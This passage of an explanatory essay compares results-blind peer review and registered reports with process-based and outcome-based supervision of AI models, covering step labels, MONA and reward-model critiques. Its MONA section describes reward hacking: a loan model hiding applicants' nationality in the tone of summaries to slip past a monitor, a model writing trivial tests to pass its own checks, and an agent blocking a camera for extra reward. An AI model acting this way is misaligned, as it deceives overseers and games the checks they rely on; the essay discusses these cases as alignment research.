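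*Publication Bias in Academic Decision-Making in Clinical Psychology* (2025) found a similar preference among 303 researchers, who each judged 16 fictitious abstracts. The researchers thought studies without significant results were less likely to be submitted, read or cited, but they did not penalise results that contradicted the study's own hypothesis. This doesn't conflict with Mahoney's finding, because the reader may not believe the study's hypothesis. They answered each question quickly and then again after reflection, and rarely changed their answers. If raters behave the same way, asking them to think again will do little to correct a grade that the result has already influenced.

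### Reviewing a study with the results removed

These experiments give good reason to hide results from reviewers, but apart from Mahoney's small blinded group, they don't show how reviewers judge a paper without them. The journal *Comparative Political Studies* tried results-free review in 2015 for a special issue. Authors could submit a plan for a study not yet carried out, or a finished paper with every mention of the results removed. The journal would decide whether to publish before reviewers or editors saw any findings. Findley, Jensen and colleagues, who edited the issue, describe how this went in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?* (2016).

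The editors received 19 submissions. An author withdrew one, the editors rejected eight without review, and ten went to reviewers. Three of those were accepted. The editors had no trouble finding reviewers. Of the 43 people they asked, 37% declined, compared with the journal's usual 47%.

Reviewers wrote much more than usual about theory, whether the proposed test fitted the theory, and whether the authors knew enough about the country they planned to study. They also objected to papers that listed so many hypotheses that one was almost bound to succeed. Readers of the finished paper may never learn about the hypotheses that failed. Findley and colleagues thought the reviews were better than average, and the journal's regular editors agreed. But nobody reviewed the same papers with their results included, so the improvement is an impression from people who had set up the pilot and hoped it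 would work.

Reviewers found it hardest to decide what a null result would be worth. They repeatedly asked whether a study would still contribute anything if its hypothesis failed, and concluded that it wouldn't for many of the rejected papers and one of the accepted ones. Sometimes this was because they found the theory implausible from the start. Findley and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who never believed that sunspots influence social movements and would learn nothing from a study confirming that they don't.

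A reviewer's beliefs can affect the grade even when the results are hidden, because the question already reveals what the researchers hope to find. Reviewers who can't see a result may imagine one and grade that. One of Mahoney's blinded referees said the study would deserve publication only if the rewarded children had done worse.

Authors who expect to be reviewed without their results may also change what they study. They may prefer a cautious next step in an established line of research, which is interesting whichever way it turns out, to a bold new theory, which is interesting mainly if it succeeds. The guest editors disagreed about whether more cautious research would be good for political science. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) finds that review after the results are known favours riskier projects. It treats peer review in general as influencing which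 questions researchers choose, as well as which answers get published.

One of the three accepted studies ended in a null result. Its authors told The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, that they were relieved the work would still be published, and that reviewers' suggestions had improved the experiment while they could still change it. They also said that early acceptance had limited their ability to make improvements they thought of later.

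### Why the journal's editors did not want to repeat it

The journal's regular editors, Ben Ansell and David Samuels, approved the pilot, but it did not convince them. In *Journal Editors and "Results-Free" Research* (2016), they called their comments on it a cautionary note. They also set out their objections in the Monkey Cage discussion, and said they were unlikely to use the process again.

They doubted that reviewers could know whether a submission was free of its results. An author can finish a study, see what worked, rewrite the design to fit, and send in the design alone. Some reviewers for the special issue refused to believe that authors hadn't done this. Publicly registering a plan in advance doesn't fully prevent the problem, because an author could register several plans and submit only the one that worked.

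Ansell and Samuels also thought that hiding the results removed some of the scrutiny that makes peer review useful. Reviewers normally question the analysis and ask for further checks. If they have no data to question, editors have to do this work after the journal has promised to publish. Ansell and Samuels added that much influential research is valuable because of what it found, and they weren't sure that null results were a good use of a journal's limited space.

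Their remaining objection concerned research that can't be separated from its results. Nearly all the designs they received were for experiments or studies much like them, and nobody submitted a historical comparison or an ethnographic study. Findley and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. One is the journal's reputation for statistical work. Another is that scholars who do case studies develop the theory while examining the evidence, so they have no complete method to describe before the findings.

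Their doubts about scrutiny match an accidental finding in Mahoney's study, where referees who disliked the results tended to catch an error that most of the blinded referees missed. But the same finding weakens the case for ordinary review, because referees who liked the results missed the error even more often. More information helps only if reviewers use it the same way whatever the result.

### A randomised trial without published results

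The journal *BMC Psychology* set out to settle the question by randomly assigning real manuscripts to review with or without the results. Its publisher's press release, *New 'results free' peer-review process to be piloted for academic publishing* (2016), announced the first randomised controlled trial of the idea. In results-free review, reviewers would first judge the rationale and methods. If the journal accepted the paper in principle, the reviewers would then read all of it, and the journal could change its mind only if the results or conclusions departed unjustifiably from the stated aims and methods.

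Grant's *Reviewing Results-Free Manuscripts* reported at the time that the plan was to start with a small pilot and then randomise the manuscripts of authors who agreed. Button, Clark and colleagues gave an early account of the pilot in *Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial*. Authors had entered 14 of the first 50 manuscripts. Six had received a first decision, after an average of 46 days compared with the journal's usual 82, and the journal had accepted one. This phase had no control group, and six decisions are too few to show that results-free review is faster.

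*BMC Psychology* now describes the whole project as a closed pilot that ran from 2016 to 2020. Its page collects the articles that went through results-free review but gives no comparison with ordinary review, and the journal seems never to have published any randomised results. Their absence isn't evidence against the method, but it leaves a large gap, because the journal's trial would have tested the arrangement closest to a rater who grades a finished trace with the conclusion removed.

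### Journalists who choose studies without the results

*Can Results-Blind Selection Improve Science Communication?* (Tullett, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised test of hiding results from journalists. The 413 participants were practising journalists, editors, journalism academics and graduate students, and more than 70% of them worked or studied at universities. Each read six short summaries of real psychology studies and rated their interest in reporting on them from 1 to 7. A randomly chosen half saw summaries without the results.

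One pair of summaries covered a study whose result other researchers had reproduced and one whose result they had not, though participants didn't know which was which. Tullett and colleagues expected surprising results to draw people towards the unreliable study, and blinding to reduce this effect. Instead, people preferred the reliable study, by 4.39 to 3.77, and the gap was almost the same with and without results. Perhaps some of the unreliable ideas sounded implausible from the question alone. For example, one study reported that people rated job candidates as more suitable when the candidates' details were on a heavy clipboard.

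This is mildly good news for blinding, because hiding the results didn't make participants worse at picking out reliable studies, though it didn't make them better either.

Another pair tested whether people favour findings they already believe. The topics included whether people in a police simulation are quicker to shoot Black targets. Each participant saw one study that supported the claim and one that challenged it. Those who saw the results preferred the study that agreed with them by 0.18 points, while those who didn't preferred the other study by 0.11 points. The difference of 0.29 points was statistically significant (p = 0.03) but small. It accounted for about 1% of the variation that the rest of the analysis left unexplained (partial eta squared = 0.01).

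The result is promising but fragile. Neither preference was reliably different from zero on its own, so the experiment doesn't establish that there was a bias that blinding could remove. The data also supported only this one of the three main hypotheses. The third, that blinding would increase the preference for studies with a publicly registered plan, failed in the same way as the prediction about reliable studies.

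The groups also received different instructions. Tullett and colleagues told the blinded group to judge each study by how the researchers had designed and carried it out. The blinded group could hardly favour results they couldn't see, so the instruction isn't needed to explain why they showed no preference for results that agreed with them. But the same instruction might have removed the small preference in the other group, even with the results visible. A third group that saw the results and received the instruction would have tested this.

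### Registered reports

Journals have had much more practice with registered reports, in which reviewers judge a study before it takes place. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis. If reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. After the study, reviewers check that they did and that the conclusions fit the evidence. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, trace the idea back to the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, where Martin Johnson introduced a prototype in the mid-1970s.

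In the final stage, reviewers know the results but may not reopen the debate about the theory or methods, so their earlier judgment is like a locked grade. *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) explains that editors can't reject a study over new concerns about its methods either. This prevents reviewers who dislike the results from raising flaws they would otherwise have ignored. It also means that the journal must publish even if the results expose a real flaw that everyone missed. A developer avoids this problem by keeping separate grades from before and after raters see the outcome.

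In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% is hard to believe as a record of everything psychologists tried. Even if all their hypotheses were true, studies with 80% power would succeed only 80% of the time. The 44% is much more plausible. With 80% power and a 5% rate of false alarms, it is what we would expect if about half the hypotheses were true.

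However, the gap of 52 points doesn't measure how biased reviewers are, because much of the selection takes place before a paper reaches them. Button and colleagues cite a survey of researchers who hadn't written up their null results. Of the 26 who replied, 15 said they saw little chance of publication. Other researchers may try several analyses until one supports their hypothesis, which a registered plan discourages. Authors also choose whether to submit a registered report, and a promise to publish regardless of the result is worth most to those who suspect their hypothesis will fail. Registered reports could therefore contain riskier hypotheses than other papers.

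The same difficulty affects the evidence on quality. Soderberg and colleagues asked 353 researchers to grade 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics or by the same lead authors. According to Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), graders rated eight criteria after reading the introduction and methods, rated seven more after reading the results, and then gave four overall ratings. *Demystifying Open Science in health psychology and behavioral medicine* reports that they didn't know which papers were registered reports.

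Registered reports had higher average scores on all 19 criteria. The advantage was large for the rigour of the methods and analysis, but novelty showed no clear difference. Graders rated the methods before they read the results, so a pleasing result can't explain the higher scores for methods. The study is a good example of how to collect grades in stages, but it doesn't show that hiding results from the original reviewers made the research better. Careful researchers may be more likely to choose registered reports, and a researcher who uses both formats may save registered reports for carefully planned projects. The reviewers could also suggest improvements before the work began, so some of the benefit may come from early advice.

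Random assignment would keep researchers' own choice of format from skewing the comparison. *Measuring the Impact of Registered Reports* describes a trial, run by the Center for Open Science, in which researchers who use data from the Global Flourishing Study agree to be randomly assigned either to submit a registered report or to register a plan without advance review. The trial should show more clearly what registered reports add, but it won't separate the effect of blind review from the effects of early advice and a promise to publish.

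### How far a reviewer resembles a rater

Reviewers and raters both read a long argument, often on a subject they have opinions about, and have to decide which parts to check. The experiments with reviewers are therefore some evidence that seeing a conclusion changes how raters grade the steps. They also suggest that hiring experts won't solve the problem. Mahoney's referees put in a lot of effort, and one wrote almost 2,000 words, but they still rated the same methods differently depending on the results.

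Hiding the outcome is harder in a mathematical trace than in a report of an experiment. Editors can remove an experiment's results cleanly because the methods don't determine what the participants will do. The steps of a mathematical trace do determine the answer, so they tend to reveal it even after it has been removed. Results-blind peer review is a better model for traces that propose an experiment or recommend a decision under uncertainty.

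A developer who hides the final answer from raters also loses more evidence about the reasoning than a journal loses by hiding a study's results from reviewers. A wrong answer in arithmetic is evidence of a faulty step, but a well-designed study can find no effect, so a reviewer who marks down its methods for that has made a mistake.

Ansell and Samuels' worry about rewritten designs applies to AI models too. A model could reach an answer first and then write steps that lead to it, just as an author can write a design after seeing the data. A rater who doesn't see the conclusion can judge whether the steps are valid, but not whether the model used them to find the answer.

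The response to long lists of hypotheses is a more encouraging precedent. With no successful result to distract them, the political scientists noticed when authors had prepared an explanation for every possible outcome. A trace can have a similar flaw if it leaves several answers open until its last line. A rater who sees that line may give the trace credit for reasoning towards it, while a blinded rater is more likely to notice that the steps don't support any one answer over the others.

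## Rewarding steps compared with rewarding results

A journal that reviews papers without their results asks reviewers to grade the methods and also hides the results from them. In AI training, developers can decide separately whether to reward steps, which is process-based supervision, and whether to hide the outcome from raters, which is blinding. A developer who rewards steps but shows raters the answer may still train on grades that outcome bias has distorted.

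### Grading steps with the answer in view

Suppose two raters have to name the first faulty step in each of the four solutions to the problem of reducing 16/64 to lowest terms. One checks every step. The other looks at the answer key and assumes that a right answer means sound steps and a wrong answer means an error somewhere.

| Solution | Rater who checks the steps | Rater who relies on the answer | Outcome-based reward |
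|---|---|---|---|
| Clean division | No error | No error | Yes |
| Slip | Error in the last line | Error somewhere, perhaps in the division | No |
| Lucky cancellation | Error in the first step | No error | Yes |
| Subtraction | Error in the first step | Error in the first step | No |

The second rater approves the same two solutions that an outcome-based reward would. The labels still count as process-based supervision because each one applies to a step, but beyond the outcome, they add only a guess about where the wrong solutions went wrong. Uesato and colleagues noted that a person who evaluates intermediate steps may be judging the steps themselves or deferring to the outcome.

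Few raters would be this careless with every solution. But if they relied on the answer for only a quarter of solutions, they would still mark the lucky cancellation as flawless a quarter of the time. A model could learn from those labels that striking out digits is a sound method.

### The case for supervising process

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) argued for process-based supervision in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which both Uesato's and Lightman's teams later cited. They wrote it for Ought, a research organisation working on AI tools for reviewing scientific literature.

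"Supervise Process, not Outcomes" describes a spectrum. At one end, developers adjust every part of a system according to how well the whole system performs. At the other, people trust a result because they understand the steps that produced it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, although nobody had launched one before, because they understood its modules and deployment plan well. Archaeologists can't check the age of the first stone tools against a known answer, so they infer it from the age of the surrounding sediment.

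A system that advises a business could be trained on outcomes, on process, or on a mix of the two. An outcome-based adviser learns from returns and favours actions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser learns from actions that a human supervisor judged good in advance, after evaluating them thoroughly with AI tools. A mixed system could use the supervisor's judgement to shortlist actions, then choose among them by predicted long-term returns.

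Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to prefer rewarding process. One is that many important tasks provide no usable outcomes. Nobody can wait 30 years to learn whether a forecast about a vaccine was right before training a model on the result. If developers can train AI only on results that arrive quickly, AI will improve faster at keeping people watching videos than at policy or long-range planning. To avoid this, Stuhlmüller and Byun propose breaking long tasks into short ones that people can demonstrate and judge separately.

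Their other reason is that a system can learn to game any measure of the outcome. Developers can't write down everything they want, so they reward something that usually accompanies it. For a capable enough system, making the measurement look good, for example by compromising a sensor, may be easier than doing the job well. A system has fewer opportunities to do this when each of its parts has a role that people understand.

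They also explain why developers may reward outcomes anyway. A developer who starts with a system of understandable parts can nearly always raise its score on any one measure by adjusting all the parts together, but the parts then lose their original meaning. This happened in both computer vision and language processing, where the older structured systems could not compete.

Rewarding steps is also difficult because supervisors have to understand the work. Uesato and colleagues give the example of designing computer chips. A developer can reward a layout for low power consumption and small area without knowing how to design one, but judging each design decision takes an expert. Scarce human effort might also do more good if people spent it on specifying better outcomes.

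The argument relates to blinding because a supervisor who judges an action before it is taken can't know how it will turn out. But supervisors can still expect a particular result, and Stuhlmüller and Byun don't discuss how to stop that expectation from affecting the supervisors' judgement.

### Two early experiments in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues ran the first comprehensive comparison of process-based and outcome-based feedback on a language task, using school word problems. All their models started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The most process-based version learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. The most outcome-based version began with only five worked examples. It then generated 96 solutions to each training problem, trained on the ones that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle.

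At test time, each model again wrote 96 solutions, and the researchers chose one by a majority vote over the answers or with help from a reward model. They trained some reward models on human labels for each step and others only on whether the final answer was right. One of the two error rates in the table, "faulty reasoning", is the percentage of right answers whose solution contained at least one bad step.

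| How the model learned | How the researchers chose a solution | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
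| Rewards for right answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Rewards from a model trained on answers | Reward model trained on answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The two approaches produced similar numbers of wrong answers but differed much more in how often their reasoning was faulty. With reward models choosing the solutions, the most outcome-based method would give about 10 right answers with faulty reasoning per 100 problems, compared with about 3 for imitation combined with step labels. One faulty solution, to a problem about how many face masks a man used, reached the right answer of 12 despite including the statement that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

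The result in the last row is surprising because the model was trained with rewards from a second model that had learned only from final answers, yet its rate of faulty reasoning fell to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues found that this reward model's scores for individual steps agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a good step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may not hold in other domains, where bad steps are less likely to spoil the result. For instance, an assistant may get better ratings by manipulating people.

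What the annotators saw could have affected both the training labels and the measured error rates. They could see the reference solution when they labelled steps for training. They used the same interface to measure faulty reasoning at the end, when every solution they checked had the right answer. If this made them lenient, all the models reasoned worse than the table suggests.

Annotators agreed much less in this final check than in training. Two annotators picked the same first error 92% of the time in training, and in the final check they agreed 87% of the time on whether a solution was free of errors. But because most solutions in the final check were sound, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the score fell from 0.915 to 0.34. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to flaws behind a right answer being subtler,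 whereas a solution with a wrong answer usually contains a clear mistake. The drop could also occur if some annotators were more lenient than others.

The figures for faulty reasoning are therefore rough. The 12.4% is the average of 2.1%, if an error counts only when both annotators saw it, and 22.8%, if one is enough. For the 3.5%, the range is 0.5% to 6.5%. The ranges overlap, but the outcome-based models did worse in every comparison.

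Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI returned to the question with harder problems, a base version of GPT-4 and far more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, across 75,000 solutions. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model that estimates the probability that each step is correct, and multiplied the probabilities to score a whole solution. For example, a solution with four steps at 0.95 each scores 0.81. They used the scores only to choose the best of many finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

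Solutions chosen by the step-trained reward model had the wrong answer for 21.8% of the test problems, and both majority voting and a reward model trained on final answers did worse. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained model chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained model and 61.3% for majority voting. Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions only by their answers, so the experiment did not measure how many solutions with right answers had faulty reasoning.

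The two reward models had also trained on different sets of solutions. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using their large step-trained reward model in place of human labelers. Labels for each step worked best, followed by a single verdict from the large model on each solution, then a simple check of the final answer. The single verdict probably worked better than the answer check because the large model could reject solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

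Lightman's labelers, like Uesato's, knew the correct final answer, but not the reference solution. To get the most from each label, the researchers mainly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer. This selection made knowing the answer more useful and probably less harmful, because labelers who realised how few answers were correct had good reason to keep looking for a mistake, much as Mahoney's referees looked harder at a study whose results they disliked. But it also left relatively few chances to learn about cases like the lucky cancellation, where a right answer could persuade a labeler to stop looking.

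Annotators still saw the answer in later work. For *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators compared each model solution with the standard one before marking the model's first significant error. Neither Uesato's team nor Lightman's collected a second set of labels with the answer hidden, so we can't tell from their experiments how much hiding it would have changed the grades.

### Step labels computed from results

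Human step labels are expensive, so many developers use automatic labels, which record how often a model that continues from a step reaches the right answer. Researchers call this a Monte Carlo estimate, and Math-Shepherd, from 2024, is a well-known method that uses it.

Suppose a developer tries this on four possible first steps for simplifying 16/64, with ten continuations of each, and labels a step "correct" if at least five continuations reach 1/4. The counts below are invented, but each shows something that can happen.

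| First step | Sound? | Weaker model: right answers out of 10 | Stronger model: right answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide top and bottom by 16, which gives 1 and 4 | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Rewrite the fraction as 2⁴/2⁶ | Yes | 4 | 10 |
| Strike out both sixes | No | 10 | 10 |
| Take 15 from top and bottom, which gives 1/49 | No | 0 | 7 |

Both models give the lucky cancellation a perfect score. The weaker model marks a sound step as wrong because it has trouble with powers, and the stronger model marks the faulty subtraction as correct because it often corrects the mistake by starting again. Each model labels only two of the four steps correctly. A step's score measures how likely the model is to succeed from that point, so it depends on the model as well as the step.

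Near the end of a solution, less work remains, so the score depends more on the answer this particular solution reaches. After the last line, nothing remains to sample, so the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The developer has a separate score for every step, as process-based supervision requires, but calculated them all from the answer key. Hiding the key from human raters makes no difference, because no human rater is involved. A reward model trained on these scores can pass the outcome's influence on to every solution it grades, as Sun and colleagues suspected of the step grader they tested.

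Some developers compare each score with the one before it, to see whether the step made success more or less likely. If the weaker model solves the problem 6 times out of 10 from the start, then dividing by 16 scores +0.4, rewriting as powers −0.2, striking out the sixes +0.4 and subtracting −0.6. This shows more precisely where a solution went wrong, but the lucky cancellation of the sixes still scores as well as dividing by 16. Ten continuations are also a small sample. A step from which the model succeeds half the time could easily score anything from 2 to 8 out of 10.

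*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) reports a hand check of 450 automatic step labels used in training models to write tests that expose software bugs. The researchers changed 46 of the labels, or about 10%. The true error rate may be higher, because they could see each label when deciding whether to correct it. Firearms examiners, for example, were less likely to disagree with a colleague's conclusion when they knew what it was.

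For AI agents, which act over many steps, there may be little alternative to judging steps by their outcomes. A step in a calculation is usually either valid or not, but it is often unclear whether opening a particular web page was the right move. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that process reward models for agents therefore rely on estimates from eventual outcomes. It proposes instead that a program check each step against a declared rule about the type of input it takes and the output it should give. This check doesn't depend on how the task turns out, but it can cover only what the rule specifies.

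### MONA: approving an action before its results

The training algorithm can also make the credit for a step depend on the result. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. If the rewards for three steps are r₁, r₂ and r₃, training adjusts the first step to increase r₁ + r₂ + r₃. A first step that leads to a high r₃ therefore becomes more likely, even if the person who set r₁ knew nothing about the result.

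In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to prevent this. An overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be for the rest of the task. Training then adjusts the action to increase only its immediate reward plus this approval, and ignores everything that happens later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer at the time. The post *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* treats MONA as a newer name for the idea that Stuhlmüller and Byun described.

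The method is meant to stop reward hacking that takes more than one step. Reward hacking is when a system earns high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built three small test environments where multi-step reward hacking was possible.

In one experiment, a language model reviewed loan applications. It first summarised each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers had set up the records so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one.

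An honest summary leads to an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that secretly encodes nationality can lead to a reward of 1. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the decision also counts towards the summary, so training favours the secret code. Under MONA, only the monitor's score counts towards the summary. Both kinds of summary avoid a penalty, so the secret code has no advantage.

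The model with ordinary training scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more warmly for a Welsh applicant, whom the records favoured, than for an English one. When the researchers switched only the nationality in the application, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and switching the nationality had no effect.

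In another environment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but did better on thorough tests the researchers had withheld.

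The third was a grid game in which the agent is meant to push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the game. The agent can earn more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. Using data that Farquhar and colleagues released, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that an ordinary agent blocked the camera 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never did, and it completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

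In these environments, the researchers knew that the extra reward came from cheating, so they lost nothing they wanted by giving it up. In real tasks, MONA would also prevent a model from learning good strategies that overseers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, where they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking. They presented it as preparation for more capable systems.

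One of their experiments is directly relevant to step labels computed from results. They replaced the overseer's judgement of each loan summary with a simulated result. A frozen copy of the model made a decision from the summary, and the reward for that decision became the approval, which is close to a Monte Carlo label. Training was still short-sighted, so only the source of the approval changed. The model soon went back to encoding nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the tone influenced the copy's decisions.

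Human predictions can still reward results if people are asked to predict the wrong thing. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who sets approval with a prediction market, where traders bet on how much reward the model will eventually earn. Traders who notice the hidden nationality would expect a high reward and bid up the summary, so the overseer would reward the trick without knowing about it. Asking raters whether a step will lead to the right answer has the same weakness, so it is safer to ask whether the step makes sense and why.

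Replacing the overseer with a trained model is also difficult. Heath tried several learned versions of approval in the camera game. None of them brought back the camera trick, but this is weak evidence that the approval is safe, because the agents mostly hadn't learned to do anything useful. They were trained for a few thousand steps at most, compared with about a million in the original, and the best version completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

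MONA also contrasts with RLHS, Liang and colleagues' proposal to show raters a simulated result before they rate advice. Farquhar and colleagues see their loan experiment as a warning about that approach. But the two methods deal with different problems. A shop assistant's false claim about a television is a single bad action, and seeing the consequences helped to expose it. MONA doesn't prevent such actions, and Farquhar and colleagues say it can't stop a model from telling people what they already believe, since that takes only one step.

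MONA keeps later results out of the reward, but the overseer can still show outcome bias or belief bias by approving steps because they lead towards an answer the overseer already has in mind. A model can also gain approval by sounding convincing. To reduce the two biases, a developer would have to blind the overseer as well, for example by showing a step without the conclusion that the rest of the trace draws from it.

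### Outcome rewards and proof graders since 2025

While these researchers were trying to keep results out of the reward, much of the industry was moving toward rewarding results. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning ability came largely from such rewards. On mathematics and coding problems, a program checked the final answer or ran the code, and nobody graded the steps in between. DeepSeek's report listed process reward models among the methods that had not worked well. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether one was correct, and it worried that a model would learn to exploit a learned grader.

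A program that compares an answer with a key can't be swayed by belief or hindsight, so training that relies on it has no outcome bias in the psychological sense. But the program can't distinguish a correct division from an invalid cancellation that happens to give the right answer.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that learning from results needs no more data than learning from step rewards, apart from a factor that grows as a polynomial in the number of steps. The proof assumes that the training data covers the kinds of situation a good solution passes through. It casts doubt on whether step feedback is needed, even though a single reward at the end of a hundred steps doesn't show which step deserved it. The polynomial factor can still be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, a hundred-step problem could need 10,000 times as much data. But the proof rules out the exponential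 growth that people might have feared, and suggests that better algorithms could close much of the gap seen in experiments.

They also proved that the change in the chance of success from one step to the next, which is +0.4 for dividing by 16, can serve as an ideal step reward, meaning that a model trained on it learns to get the best results. Striking out the sixes is also worth +0.4, so the theorem gives no reason to expect sound reasoning. It settles whether developers need step feedback to get right answers. Getting right answers for the right reasons requires a different kind of step reward, based on judging the step itself.

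Developers have moved back towards grading the reasoning in mathematical proofs, because a proof problem has no final number to check. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, DeepSeek trained a grader model to find flaws in written proofs and score the proofs, and used its scores to train another model to write proofs. DeepSeek also trained a model to check whether the flaws the grader reported existed. Without this check, the grader could earn reward by correctly giving a bad proof a low score but inventing the flaws.

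Proofs make it easier to avoid bias towards a conclusion. The problem states what to prove, so every attempt ends at the same conclusion, and a grader inclined to believe it has the same reason to be lenient with all of them.

Step labels can also come from a proof checker, a program that accepts a formal step only if it follows by strict rules. *LeanPRM* (2026) translated the steps of written proofs into the language of the checker Lean and trained a grader on whether Lean accepted each one. These labels don't require sampling ways the proof might end.

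These labels are sometimes wrong. One written proof correctly used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the translation referred to the fact by a name that isn't in Lean's library, so the step was labelled "incorrect". The labels are also stricter than those in ProcessBench, a public test of finding the first error in a solution. LeanPRM's labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it makes the solution invalid. The researchers think this difference explains most of their grader's weaker results on ProcessBench, but they haven't tested that directly. The strictness could help a developer worried about lenient graders, because the people and AI models in Sun and colleagues' study did worst when a step was missing.

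### Reward models that are right for the wrong reasons

Many reward models now write a critique of two responses before choosing the better one. Developers usually train these models by outcome, rewarding them whenever their verdict matches a person's. Two 2026 papers, both by teams at the Chinese company Alibaba and its partners, examined whether the critiques deserve that reward.

As described at the start, Zongqi Wang and colleagues found that unsound reasoning behind right answers was very rare in mathematics but common in pairwise judging. In one of their examples, a model compares two explanations of the French Revolution. It correctly prefers the first, but says that both are factually correct and that the first has a better structure. A human judge had preferred the first because the second contained historical errors.

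The rate of flawed critiques with correct verdicts was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a small model trained as a judge. The team attributes the contrast with mathematics to the number of possible answers. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 60% of questions, always getting those right, and guesses on the other 40%. If each question has two possible answers, half the guesses are right, so the model gets 80% of its verdicts right, a quarter of them by luck. If each question has a thousand equally likely answers, the guesses add only 0.04 percentage points, and fewer than one in a thousand right answers is lucky.

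Because of this problem, developers of mathematics training data often remove multiple-choice questions or rewrite them so that the model has to produce the answer. A comparison between two responses can't be rewritten that way, because it has only two answers by design.

Guessing probably accounts for much of the contrast, but the team also measured the two tasks differently. For mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each solution with a reference solution and judged whether the reasoning was valid. AI graders often miss flaws when they can see the right answer. For pairwise judging, a critique counted as sound only if it resembled what a human judge had written, so a model that gave a different but equally good reason would have failed. Both choices would make the contrast look larger than it is.

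The team had a practical reason to use human critiques, which made AI graders more accurate. On 49 examples that the team had labelled carefully, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73.5% of the time and GPT-5-mini 49.0% when asked directly whether a critique was sound. When the models instead compared the critique's main points with those in a human critique, their accuracy rose to 91.8% and 85.7%. The sample is small, but the improvement is large and suggests that checking reasoning is much easier for an AI grader that has good reasons to compare it against.

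In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Binghai Wang, Yantao Liu and colleagues (2026) split each human judge's explanation into separate points and calculated what share of those points each of 19 leading models also found. Each of a model's reasons could match only one human point, so a single vague complaint couldn't count several times.

One test question asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human judge preferred the second response and gave four reasons, including that the first response never named the product and broke the limit. OpenAI's o3 chose the same response and gave three of the four reasons. The smaller o3-mini also chose it but gave none of them, instead praising its emoji and clear labels. Across the whole test, the two models chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini's score for reasons was almost 50% lower.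 Even the best models found only around 40% of the reasons humans gave.

The team calls this "deceptive alignment", which usually means that a model behaves well in training to hide different goals. Nothing in these results suggests an intention to deceive. A model that earns reward only for verdicts has no incentive to look for the real flaw when a superficial one leads to the same verdict. The score for reasons fell during training on verdicts alone.

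Both teams then added a reward for reasons, but they combine it with the reward for the verdict differently. Zongqi Wang and colleagues give 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right one, and a bonus of up to 1 if the critique resembles the human one, so a right verdict with worthless reasons still earns at least half the maximum. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* multiplies the score for reasons by the score for the verdict, so the same response earns nothing.

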